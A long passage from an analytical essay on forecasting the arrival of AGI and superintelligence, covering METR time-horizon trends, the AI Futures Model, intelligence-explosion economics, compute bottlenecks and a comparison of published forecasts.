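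Those assumptions can be tested fairly soon. Suppose a forecaster is 70% sure that both hold, and otherwise expects full automation much later. If 28 months pass without it, the forecaster has ruled out about half of the range and should be only 54% sure. After 46 months without it, the forecaster should conclude that at least one assumption was wrong, or that the work needed a horizon longer than a century.

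### The AI Futures Model

The most detailed forecast of this kind is the *AI Futures Model* (2025), built by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. It predicts when AI will reach a series of milestones, ending with superintelligence. An early milestone is the automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

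The original version started with a guess at the horizon an automated coder would need. It then estimated how much effective compute would bring AI to that horizon and when developers would have it. It also allowed for AI speeding up AI research along the way. The forecasters give probability distributions for the uncertain inputs, so the model produces many possible trajectories.

The required horizon represents difficulty in this model, and impressions of new systems can change estimates of it considerably. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo cut his median estimate of the required horizon from three years of work to one, at 80% reliability, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his assumed doubling time of four months, the cut brings the date forward by about six months. He had previously assumed a doubling time of 5.5 months, and if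 ten doublings remain, that change brings the date forward by another 15 months.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had come to see huge weaknesses in the method by August, as they explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They did not know which horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, or how many times faster engineers at AI companies work with AI. They assume that the uplift minus one keeps doubling at a steady rate. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI and the extra 0.5 doubles every six months, they will work five times as fast after 18 months. The uplift that marks full automation is still a guess, but it concerns the work that AI has to take over rather than a set of test tasks.

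In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI, and would not have been surprised if the overall pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

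The forecasters left the model's inputs unchanged, discarded every trajectory that did not match the new estimate, and based their forecast on the rest. All of them now think AI that can replace a company's human researchers will likely arrive in 2027. The arithmetic resembles updating on failure, except that this evidence removed most of the hard cases from the prior rather than the easy ones.

But when fewer than one in 25 trajectories survives, the forecaster should also doubt the model that produced them. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake but reached no firm conclusion. The forecast also depends on how much history the trajectories must match. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the forecast moved later, because many of the trajectories that fitted November alone had been accelerating faster than that.

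### Whether the doublings will continue

Early in 2026 a forum essay, *METR Time Horizons* (2026), noted that time horizons were growing tenfold a year. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts, took up a sizable share of computing budgets. METR's November figure is still tenfold a year. Other forecasters have been too cautious. Cotra, who now works at METR, made predictions for 2026 on 14 January. The next month, in Planned Obsolescence's *i underestimated ai capabilities again* (2026), she wrote that her software engineering predictions already looked much too conservative.

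The doubling time could change. The table shows what happens if the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% more or 10% less time than the one before.

| Required horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% slower | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (a working month) | 9 months | 10 months | 9 months |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 22 months | 29 months | 17 months |
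| 20,000 hours (a decade) | 34 months | 53 months | 23 months |
| 200,000 hours (a century) | 46 months | 87 months | 27 months |

The choice hardly matters if only a working month is needed, but if a century is needed, it changes the wait from just over two years to more than seven. In the last column, doubling times shrink so quickly that the horizon becomes infinite after 36 months, so the forecast gives a date even for someone who thinks no finite horizon is enough. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Model's setting for this effect could by itself move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

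When METR compared curves in March 2025, a constant doubling time for task length fitted the record much better than a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. There is still a reasonable case for faster doublings, since a person who can run a five-year project probably needs few new skills to run a ten-year one.

Errors in the horizons affect the forecast less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though the horizons could be 2.3 times too long or too short. A 2.3-fold error in the horizons moves the forecast by only about four months. Wiblin points out that METR's professionals see each piece of software for the first time, and that someone who knew it well might need a tenth of the time in some cases. If that were true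 of every task, it would delay the forecast arrival by a year. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which could also distort the doubling time.

A larger problem is that models are outgrowing the tests. In January METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks, but only 31 took a person eight hours or longer. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The harder tasks in the November report helped, but Kinniment and colleagues still say capabilities are getting harder to measure. To time people on month-long tasks, METR would have to pay several professionals for a month per task, and nobody can time a person on a century of work. Forecasters will therefore have to assume that the trend holds over most of the range in the table.

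Models now score close to the maximum on other tests too. In September 2025, when OpenAI released GDPval, a set of well-specified office tasks from 44 professions, the best models beat professionals about 40% of the time. By July 2026, graders preferred the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time, although these graders were AI models. A score this high shows that a model has passed a certain level of difficulty, but not by how much.

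Gregory Lewis (2026) makes a more basic objection in *General capability*. One more degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature, but no measure of AI has units that always stand for the same increase in capability. Hours of human work have this problem too. The improvement that takes a model from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks may be much larger or smaller than the improvement from 1,000 hours to 2,000, so a steady trend over short tasks is limited evidence about long ones.

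### Test tasks and real work

The horizon also depends on the kind of task. For large software projects that are easy to check and need few new ideas, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026. Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds much shorter horizons in data that OpenAI and Google released about their internal research. For the best models of 1 September, he extrapolates METR's trend to an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times his central estimate from OpenAI's data, which works out at about 12 minutes.

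If horizons on real work are much shorter but double just as fast, the forecast arrival date becomes later by a fixed amount. Naam argues that these horizons are also growing much more slowly. The 12-month doubling time below is only an illustration.

| Horizon today | Doubling time | Wait until a working month | Wait until a century of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 hours | 3.6 months | 9 months | 3.9 years |
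| 12 minutes | 3.6 months | 2.9 years | 6 years |
| 12 minutes | 12 months | 9.7 years | 20 years |

Naam's comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because he extrapolates from other benchmark scores rather than using direct METR measurements, and he has no comparable data from Anthropic, which may be ahead. Impossible tasks could also distort the result, since no model can succeed 80% of the time if more than a fifth of what researchers ask for cannot be done. But other tests also suggest a gap. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful.

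Wiblin describes a café in Stockholm that Andon Labs put under an AI manager. The AI found electricity and broadband suppliers, and manages two baristas over Slack. It also ordered 120 eggs for a café with no way to cook them, and the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Most new cafés fail under human managers too, and Wiblin thinks AI is clearly getting better at such messy work. But nobody has measured whether it is improving as fast there as on tasks that a computer can score. METR has found similar exponential trends in several other fields, at different levels, which favours the second row of the table over the third. This evidence is not conclusive, because those trends also come from tests.

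### One missing ability

Most of the remaining difficulty could lie in one ability that current AI lacks, but all these forecasts treat it as similar to the difficulty already overcome.

Patel's candidate for the remaining difficulty is learning on the job. In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay, he imagines a saxophone teacher who gives each student one attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes notes for the next one to read before trying. Nobody would learn to play this way, he says, however good the notes became. He thinks improving an AI's written instructions is much the same, because the model loses whatever it picked up during a session when the session ends.

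Kokotajlo replied that he and Patel hardly disagreed about when AI would automate coding. But he expected learning on the job to follow much sooner than Patel did, because automated coders would speed up the research needed for it. He gave even odds that AI would have this ability by the end of 2028. In his view, it could take as much research as Patel thought and still arrive years earlier.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher, doubts that the ability is missing at all. AI models are worse than people at judging whether they have done something well, and they learn less from each example, but Greenblatt considers these differences of degree and sees AI improving at both. He expects AI to automate AI research before it learns as efficiently as the best people. He estimates that a human lifetime uses about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a few thousand times less than the largest training runs. If AI learned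 as efficiently as a person, developers would already have enough computing power for vastly superhuman systems. So if Patel is right about what is missing, very little difficulty might remain after researchers find it.

The mathematician's question of what justifies an extrapolation is central to *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 debate between Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski. Benson-Tilsen argues that a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas. In his view, evolution found them through an enormous search, and people have found few of them. He sees no reason to infer from the growing list of tasks AI can perform that it will soon come up with original ideas. He cites its poor results on truly new problems and the fact that it needs far more data than a person does.

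Demski agreed about the weaknesses but thought developers would get around them, as they had before. A model trained only to imitate text can at best match what people write. Training on human ratings raised the limit to what people can recognise as good, and training on problems with checkable answers raised it again. He also pointed to the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers reached roughly GPT-2's language ability using about as much text as a person learns from.

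An audience member at an earlier discussion had compared this to whack-a-mole. Each time a critic names an obstacle, an optimist can suggest a way past it, but there are probably other obstacles that nobody has named. Demski accepted the comparison and answered that researchers can keep trying until they have overcome every obstacle. They may not even need to, if AI becomes good enough at research to take over the work. This is a good reply to the claim that unknown obstacles will stop progress altogether, but a weaker defence of an early date, because each extra attempt takes time.

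Some of the missing abilities have since appeared. Demski had complained that when he asked a model to prove a new theorem, the proof usually contained a basic logical error. Wiblin reports that in May 2026 an OpenAI model used ordinary step-by-step reasoning, without mathematical software, to refute Erdős's conjecture about distances. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought it would take a decade to make them work. Two months later he wrote that they had transformed his profession. Wiblin found no progress in the meantime on continual learning or the other supposed obstacles. As far as he could tell, developers had simply used more data and computing power, until models made few enough mistakes at each step to finish long tasks.

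This record should make a forecaster less confident about any particular obstacle. But it shows only that AI could do without learning on the job in programming, where a computer can check the results. It doesn't show that AI can do without such learning when running a café. Benson-Tilsen could also point out that the refutation of Erdős's conjecture combined techniques already in the mathematical literature. Human mathematicians do the same, though, so he would need to say in advance what kind of result would count as an original idea.

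### Why there may be no clear sign

Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) argues that even shortly before success, it will not be obvious that success is near. In 1901 Wilbur Wright guessed despondently that human flight was fifty years away, in Yudkowsky's version, rather than the thousand sometimes quoted. Even the shorter guess was wrong by 48 years. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

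Yudkowsky's explanation is that people judge how far away an advance is by whether they can see how to achieve it, and not seeing how feels much the same fifty years before success as two years before. To know that AGI is decades away, someone would have to know which pieces are missing and how hard each is to find, and people rarely know that until they have nearly finished. Most observers are in an even worse position, because they judge by their own knowledge when success depends on what the leading project knows. Researchers also tend to imagine doing the remaining work with today's tools, although a machine learning student can often do in a week what the whole field could barely manage five years earlier.

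He once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively offered answers: unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything, and scoring 80% to 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to. A few months later, a breakthrough raised scores on Winograd schemas, though they stayed below 80%.

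Yudkowsky chose Wright and Fermi because they were wrong, so their cases cannot show how often experts misjudge a technology that is close. Neither man also had anything like METR's trend to look at. Yudkowsky allows that such evidence can exist without being a fire alarm, his term for a signal that makes it socially acceptable for everyone to react at once. Smoke under a door is not one, because people can always argue about what it means. In the experiment that gave him the idea, students alone in a room filling with smoke reported it 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10% of the time.

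The evidence of late 2026 fits his description well. METR's assessment of Anthropic was the main reason Lifland and colleagues brought their forecasts forward, but outsiders cannot check most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to keep it from competitors. Even METR was unsure what to conclude from this evidence, and reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations. In a separate summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called the model a substantial step forward on tasks with checkable answers. It thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain about this.

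## From human-level AI to superintelligence: a second unknown

Nearly all the priors described so far concern AGI or transformative AI. A forecast for superintelligence also needs an estimate of how much more effort it takes to get there from AGI. Past technologies are a poor guide to this, because people did the research behind them. After AGI, AI could do the research, and effort could accumulate much faster.

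The size of the gap depends partly on the definition of superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), defines it as a system more intelligent and capable than large organisations of people. The report describes four routes from AGI to superintelligence, which could all operate at once: further scaling, a new paradigm, large groups of AI agents, and AI that improves AI.

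If a large group of AGIs is enough for superintelligence, the gap between the two may be small, because developers could run many copies as soon as they had one AGI. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day, and that an AI uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher one working day. That gives a workforce equivalent to 20 million researchers, though they consider anything from 2 million to 200 million plausible. This assumes that AI as good as an expert researcher would cost no more to run than today's systems. If superintelligence needs a new paradigm instead, its difficulty could be as hard to predict as that of AGI.

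Nobody also knows how much capability each extra order of magnitude of effort would add. Genewein and colleagues think capabilities might grow in proportion to effective compute, or each equal step might need several times more of it than the last. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) points out that people differ only modestly in brain size and education, yet the best researchers in some fields are hundreds of times more productive than their peers. This suggests that small improvements beyond the human level could matter a great deal, though luck and reputation also affect how much a researcher achieves.

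### A gap of three orders of magnitude

Suppose superintelligence takes a thousand times as much total effort as AGI. If total effort grows 2.5-fold a year, closing the gap takes about 7.5 years. If AI labour makes total effort grow tenfold every six months, the gap closes in 1.5 years.

Growth that fast is not far above what current trends suggest. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that human research effort worldwide grows about 4% a year. They also estimate that the computing power available to run AI models grows 2.5-fold a year, while the models need only a tenth as much of it to run each year. Together, these trends could support an AI research workforce that grows 25-fold a year, and they think improvements made after a model's initial training could raise that to 75-fold. Once AI contributes as much research as people do, total research effort would soon grow at nearly the same rate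 as AI's.

| Growth in total effort | Time to cover three orders of magnitude | Time to cover six |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year | 7.5 years | 15 years |
| Tenfold a year | 3 years | 6 years |
| 25-fold a year | 2.1 years | 4.3 years |
| Tenfold every six months | 1.5 years | 3 years |

The second row matches Genewein and colleagues' conservative estimate of growth in effective compute. They multiply a 1.5-fold gain from better hardware, a 2.5-fold gain from higher spending and a threefold gain from better algorithms.

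Faster growth also makes the size of the gap matter less. A forecaster who thinks the gap could be anything up to six orders of magnitude has 15 years of uncertainty in the first row and only three in the last. Most of the uncertainty about the date then comes from the growth rate, and current trends are a poor guide to it because human researchers produced most of the progress behind them. The forecast therefore depends on whether AI researchers could sustain that growth.

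### When progress speeds itself up

The basic model holds computing power fixed, so that AI can improve only through better software. Let R be the total research effort so far and S the performance of the software, measured by how much research a fixed stock of chips can do. If each doubling of R yields r doublings of S, then S is proportional to R^r. Once AI does all the research, the effort added each year is proportional to S, so with a constant c:

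dR/dt = cR^r

Dividing by R gives a growth rate of cR^(r − 1), which rises with R if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1. Each doubling of total effort takes twice as much work as the one before, but the AI workforce is by then 2^r times as productive, so the doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long.

The table applies this to the gap of three orders of magnitude, or about ten doublings, and assumes the first doubling takes six months.

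| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 52% longer | 61 years |
| 0.7 | 23% longer | 15 years |
| 1 | The same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 2.9 years |
| 1.9 | 46% shorter | 1.1 years |
| 3.6 | 84% shorter | 7 months |

Economists usually write the model in a more general form, which Chan and colleagues also use:

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) E^λ

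Here A is software quality and E is research labour. The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers speed up progress, and β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, E is proportional to A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β). Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is greater than 1. The simpler version above assumes λ is 1.

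The value of r must eventually fall below 1, since software cannot improve forever on the same chips. But for AI to go quickly from human level to superintelligence, r only has to stay high during that transition.

### Estimates of r

At Forethought, Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025) treated r much as Cotton-Barratt treats difficulty, giving it a log-uniform prior from 0.4 to 3.6. The median is 1.2, and the chance that r is above 1 is 58%. Their other two inputs were how far software can improve before it reaches its limits and how much progress speeds up when AI first takes over the research, which they put at between twofold and 32-fold. They estimated a 60% chance that AI would then fit more than three years of progress at recent rates into less than one year, and a 20% chance of more than ten. Because of the initial speed-up, progress could be very fast for a while even if r is below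 1.

Data narrow this range only a little. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, found suggestive but highly uncertain evidence that r is above 1. Chan and colleagues' central estimates of r for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9, but only one of the 90% intervals (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21) excludes values below 1.

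Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly software progress would accelerate if the central estimates, which average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, held after full automation. Each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, progress would become ten times as fast in about 17 months. But a λ of 1.40 means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists normally assume that duplicated work limits the gain to twofold at most. With a λ of 1 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months.

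The estimates may also be too high because they come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the progress researchers credit to better software may have depended on larger machines. They may be too low because most leave out improvements after a model's initial training. The measure of research effort is also weak, because Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in each area. They want experiments to settle the matter. One reader replied that it would be more useful to study the tasks AI would have to take over and what stops it from doing them.

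### More researchers or better ones

The basic model treats doubling the number of AI researchers as equivalent to making the same researchers twice as good. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

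Tadepalli separates efficiency, which is how much research a chip can do on tasks AI has already mastered, from capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can do at all. An explosion needs returns above 1 on both. If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck on the remaining tasks, and if only capability improves, developers have to spread the same chips over more tasks.

Even unlimited AI labour is worth little until AI can do most of the tasks. If AI can do a share α of them, and σ measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less on another, research can speed up by at most:

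1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

With Tadepalli's value of 0.61 for σ, AI that can do half of the tasks can speed up research at most sixfold. If it can do 90%, the limit is about 370-fold.

Using the growth of METR's time horizons to measure capability, Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 on capability, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The estimate for efficiency is 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. An intelligence explosion occurs in 49% of simulations. The share rises from zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% in the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so 49% is probably too high for progress through software alone.

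In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and calculate that the feedback sustains itself only if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. In a survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. If the gain was zero at the start of that period, each point added about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would imply only 2% to 4% per point.

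They conclude that the feedback is still too weak but is getting stronger. Their threshold is uncertain, though, because it assumes that research effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple every year. They also cite an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year when researchers count the whole training process. If effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, and a gain of 9% would be enough. Another estimate they cite, 2.5-fold a year, raises the threshold to 18%. Like the results of Tadepalli's simulations, theirs depend heavily on how fast efficiency is improving, and companies publish little about that.

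### Experiments need computing power

AI researchers have to test their ideas, which takes computing power. According to Cunningham and colleagues, experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024, and final training runs used only 10%.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, 2025) shows that the outcome depends on how well extra research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. The condition on r applies if labour is a good substitute. If it is a poor one, the available chips limit how much research any number of AI researchers can do. An explosion would then require each discovery to make later ones so much easier that progress would accelerate even with a fixed number of human researchers, and there is no sign of that in historical data.

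A simple formula shows how much this could matter for the gap of three orders of magnitude. Suppose labour, L, and computing power for experiments, K, both start at 1, and the pace of research is:

pace = 2 / (1/L + 1/K)

If L becomes infinite while K stays at 1, the pace only doubles. If K grows 2.5-fold a year and AI labour is unlimited from the start, closing the gap takes 6.8 years, much closer to the original 7.5 years than to 1.5.

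The shortage of computing power could also come later. If effort grows tenfold in the first six months and then only 2.5-fold a year, the total is 5.5 years. If effort grows a hundredfold before the slowdown, the total is 3.5 years.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well labour substitutes for computing power, but their results were inconclusive. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Researchers can already predict some results of large runs from very small ones, and AI might get better at this. But small experiments can miss improvements that work only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues warn that if many algorithmic improvements are like this, better algorithms could stop raising capabilities until developers have more computing power for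 training.

Each round of improvement also takes time. In the basic equation, any r above 1 produces infinite progress in a finite time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, proves that this cannot happen if AI improves in separate rounds, unless the length of a round shrinks rapidly towards zero. The gap between human-level AI and superintelligence could still be short. Some training runs now take three months or more, but even at four rounds a year, effort needs to grow only 5.6-fold per round to cover three orders of magnitude in a year.

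### How far AI speeds up AI research today

AI now does a large share of the work at the leading companies. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. Between March and August 2026, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26%. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power used by AI coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

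AI progress has sped up much less than coding. At Anthropic, the code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but METR estimated in October that the company's overall pace of AI progress was about twice the historical rate. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, which may explain part of the difference. The rest could come from work other than coding. If coding took 57% of researchers' time and became eight times faster while their other work did not speed up, research as a whole would go twice as fast. Even instant coding would make it only 2.3 times as fast.

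AI is also improving at some of that other work. According to Anthropic figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers in 64% of comparisons of their research decisions in April 2026, up from 50% for models from 2025. But GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced people can solve in hours or days.

### Does AI research need more than coding?

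Forethought and the AI Futures Project both take a short gap seriously. In the scenario *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives within about a year of AI that codes better than any human. The best argument for this view holds even if r eventually falls below 1. AI research takes place mostly on computers and often has clear measures of success, and developers can put a better model to work on the next one almost at once. If a company gained the equivalent of millions of expert researchers, its research could advance a long way before slowing down, even with sharply diminishing returns. Ord adds that models based on efficiency may understate what is possible, because AI could also make its successors more intelligent.

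Ord nevertheless thinks that self-improvement will probably not cause an explosion. In July 2026 he argued that coding may not be the bottleneck in AI research, because researchers also have to choose which experiments are worth running, notice important conceptual problems and invent new architectures. AI may be able to drive progress if it comes mainly from making many small improvements and keeping those that work. But progress may instead depend on rare ideas, such as building intelligence from networks of simple units, and Ord sees no evidence yet that AI can supply them. Even if AI had the full range of human research skills, growing complexity might cancel out its extra effort.

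Since then, AI has solved the Navier–Stokes problem and helped a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, which makes it harder to argue that AI cannot find important new ideas. But people had posed both problems long before, and a computer could check the proofs, so neither result shows whether AI can decide which questions about intelligence are worth asking. Still, a need for new ideas would not by itself make the gap long, because millions of AI researchers could work through a list of such questions more easily than a few thousand people could.

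AI could also speed up only part of its own development. Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. However much AI improves that process, the total cost can't fall by more than half. Cunningham and colleagues expect temporary "growth spurts" for this reason. They also think AI progress is more likely to accelerate soon on tasks whose answers are easy to check than across all human work. AI could therefore become superhuman at parts of AI research before anyone has built AGI. The path to AGI and the path from AGI to superintelligence would then overlap, so a forecaster could not simply add the two times together.

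The last part of the gap may depend on experience. Ord compares a newly built superintelligence to an exceptionally bright graduate who still lacks the knowledge needed to run a large company or become a partner in a law firm. He thinks gaining that knowledge could take from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. Copies of the system could pool what they learn and practise in simulations, but they would still have to wait for events that happen only once a decade. If superintelligence has to outperform people at virtually all cognitive tasks, including those in these jobs, some of the remaining difficulty is the time it takes to gain experience, which extra research effort may do little to shorten.

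## What forecasts say now and how earlier ones have fared

Forecasters who have studied most of this evidence still disagree by more than a decade about when advanced AI will arrive, partly because they differ on how much difficulty remains and partly because they are forecasting different events.

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development by much. In a conversation later that month, summarized in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed mainly about the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50% and Erdil at around 20%. Shane Legg, a co-founder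 of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance that "minimal AGI", a lower bar than the other two, will arrive before 2028, according to Digg (November 2026).

Ord's forecast is later and much wider. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), his median for transformative AI is 2038 and his 80% range is 3 to 100 years, meaning he sees a 10% chance that it arrives within 3 years and a 90% chance that it arrives within 100. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave even later dates, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

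| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Legg | November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Intelligence explosion producing AI beyond any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
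| 80,000 Hours | October 2026 | AI better than people at almost all cognitive tasks | Over 50% by 2035 |
| Ord | March 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038, 80% range 2029 to 2126 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 |

The researchers' date depends heavily on the wording of the question. Asked in the same survey when machines could fully automate every occupation, they gave a median answer of 2116. Yet if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could presumably do every job too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists this sensitivity among the known weaknesses of expert surveys, and adds that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their own field.

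### An early peak and a long tail

In most of the full distributions, the probability per year climbs to a peak within a few years and then falls slowly over several decades. Ord's example is Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It peaked in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

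Suppose the wait for AI follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) with a median of 12 years and an 80% range of 2 to 72 years. The peak, median and mean of such a distribution are far apart.

| Summary | Wait | Chance that AI has arrived by then |
|---|---|---|
| Peak (the most likely time) | 1.7 years | 8% |
| Median | 12 years | 50% |
| Mean (the average wait) | 32 years | 76% |

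One forecaster could truthfully give any of these figures. The mean is so late because a small chance of an extremely long wait raises it, and it is infinite for anyone who thinks AI might never arrive. The peak is the most misleading of the three, because people tend to hear "the most likely year" as "probably by that year".

80,000 Hours expects inputs to slow around 2030. Each later year would then cover less of the remaining range of difficulty, which helps to produce the forecast's long tail. The AI Futures Project gives a similar reason for the long tail in its own forecast. It adds that evidence for a later date can make a forecaster less certain of the timing, because the same doubt about difficulty is spread over more years.

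*AI 2027* shows how easily people misread a forecast's most likely year. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. Ord writes that most people treat a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining", and he expects critics to call the forecast a failure if 2027 passes without AGI.

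His alternative is to describe the whole range. Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution gave a 28% chance of arrival in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. A policymaker who heard only the median would plan for arrival in the next term and, on this distribution, have a 65% chance of being wrong. When ranges are wide, people can also seem to disagree more than they do. Someone who warns that AI could transform the world within a few years and someone who says 10 to 20 years is more likely may have the same distribution in mind, and Ord's own distribution is consistent with both statements.

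### Forecasts that have not come due

It is too early to judge most of the older forecasts. Cotra's 2020 report gave transformative AI an 8% chance of being affordable before 2030, and Davidson's 2021 report gave AGI an 8% chance by 2036. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median expert estimate of a 50% chance by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. All three put the chance of AGI by the end of 2026 below 50%, so its absence hardly helps to choose between them. It does count against Moravec's forecast of human-level AI by around 2010.

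Fallenstein and Mennen's 2013 forecast is harder to judge because it predicted when researchers would have a clear path to AGI. Under a Pareto distribution of shape 1 counted from 1956, there was about a one in six chance of this happening by January 2025. That month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a statement quoted by 80,000 Hours that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. If Altman was right, researchers found the path early, but not improbably early under the model. Anyone who thinks a basic idea is still missing will say they haven't found it yet.

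Whether or not AGI arrives by 2036, the outcome won't prove Davidson's 8% wrong, since events with an 8% chance happen about one time in twelve. Forecasters who have made hundreds of similar predictions can test their probabilities directly by checking whether about 8% of the events they rated at 8% happened. That test isn't possible here because AGI can arrive for the first time only once.

One event can still shift trust between forecasters. Suppose someone equally trusts Davidson's forecast of an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a rival forecast of 50%. If AGI arrives by then, they should become 86% confident in the rival forecast, because that forecast assigned the event about six times the probability. If it does not, they should become 65% confident in Davidson's.

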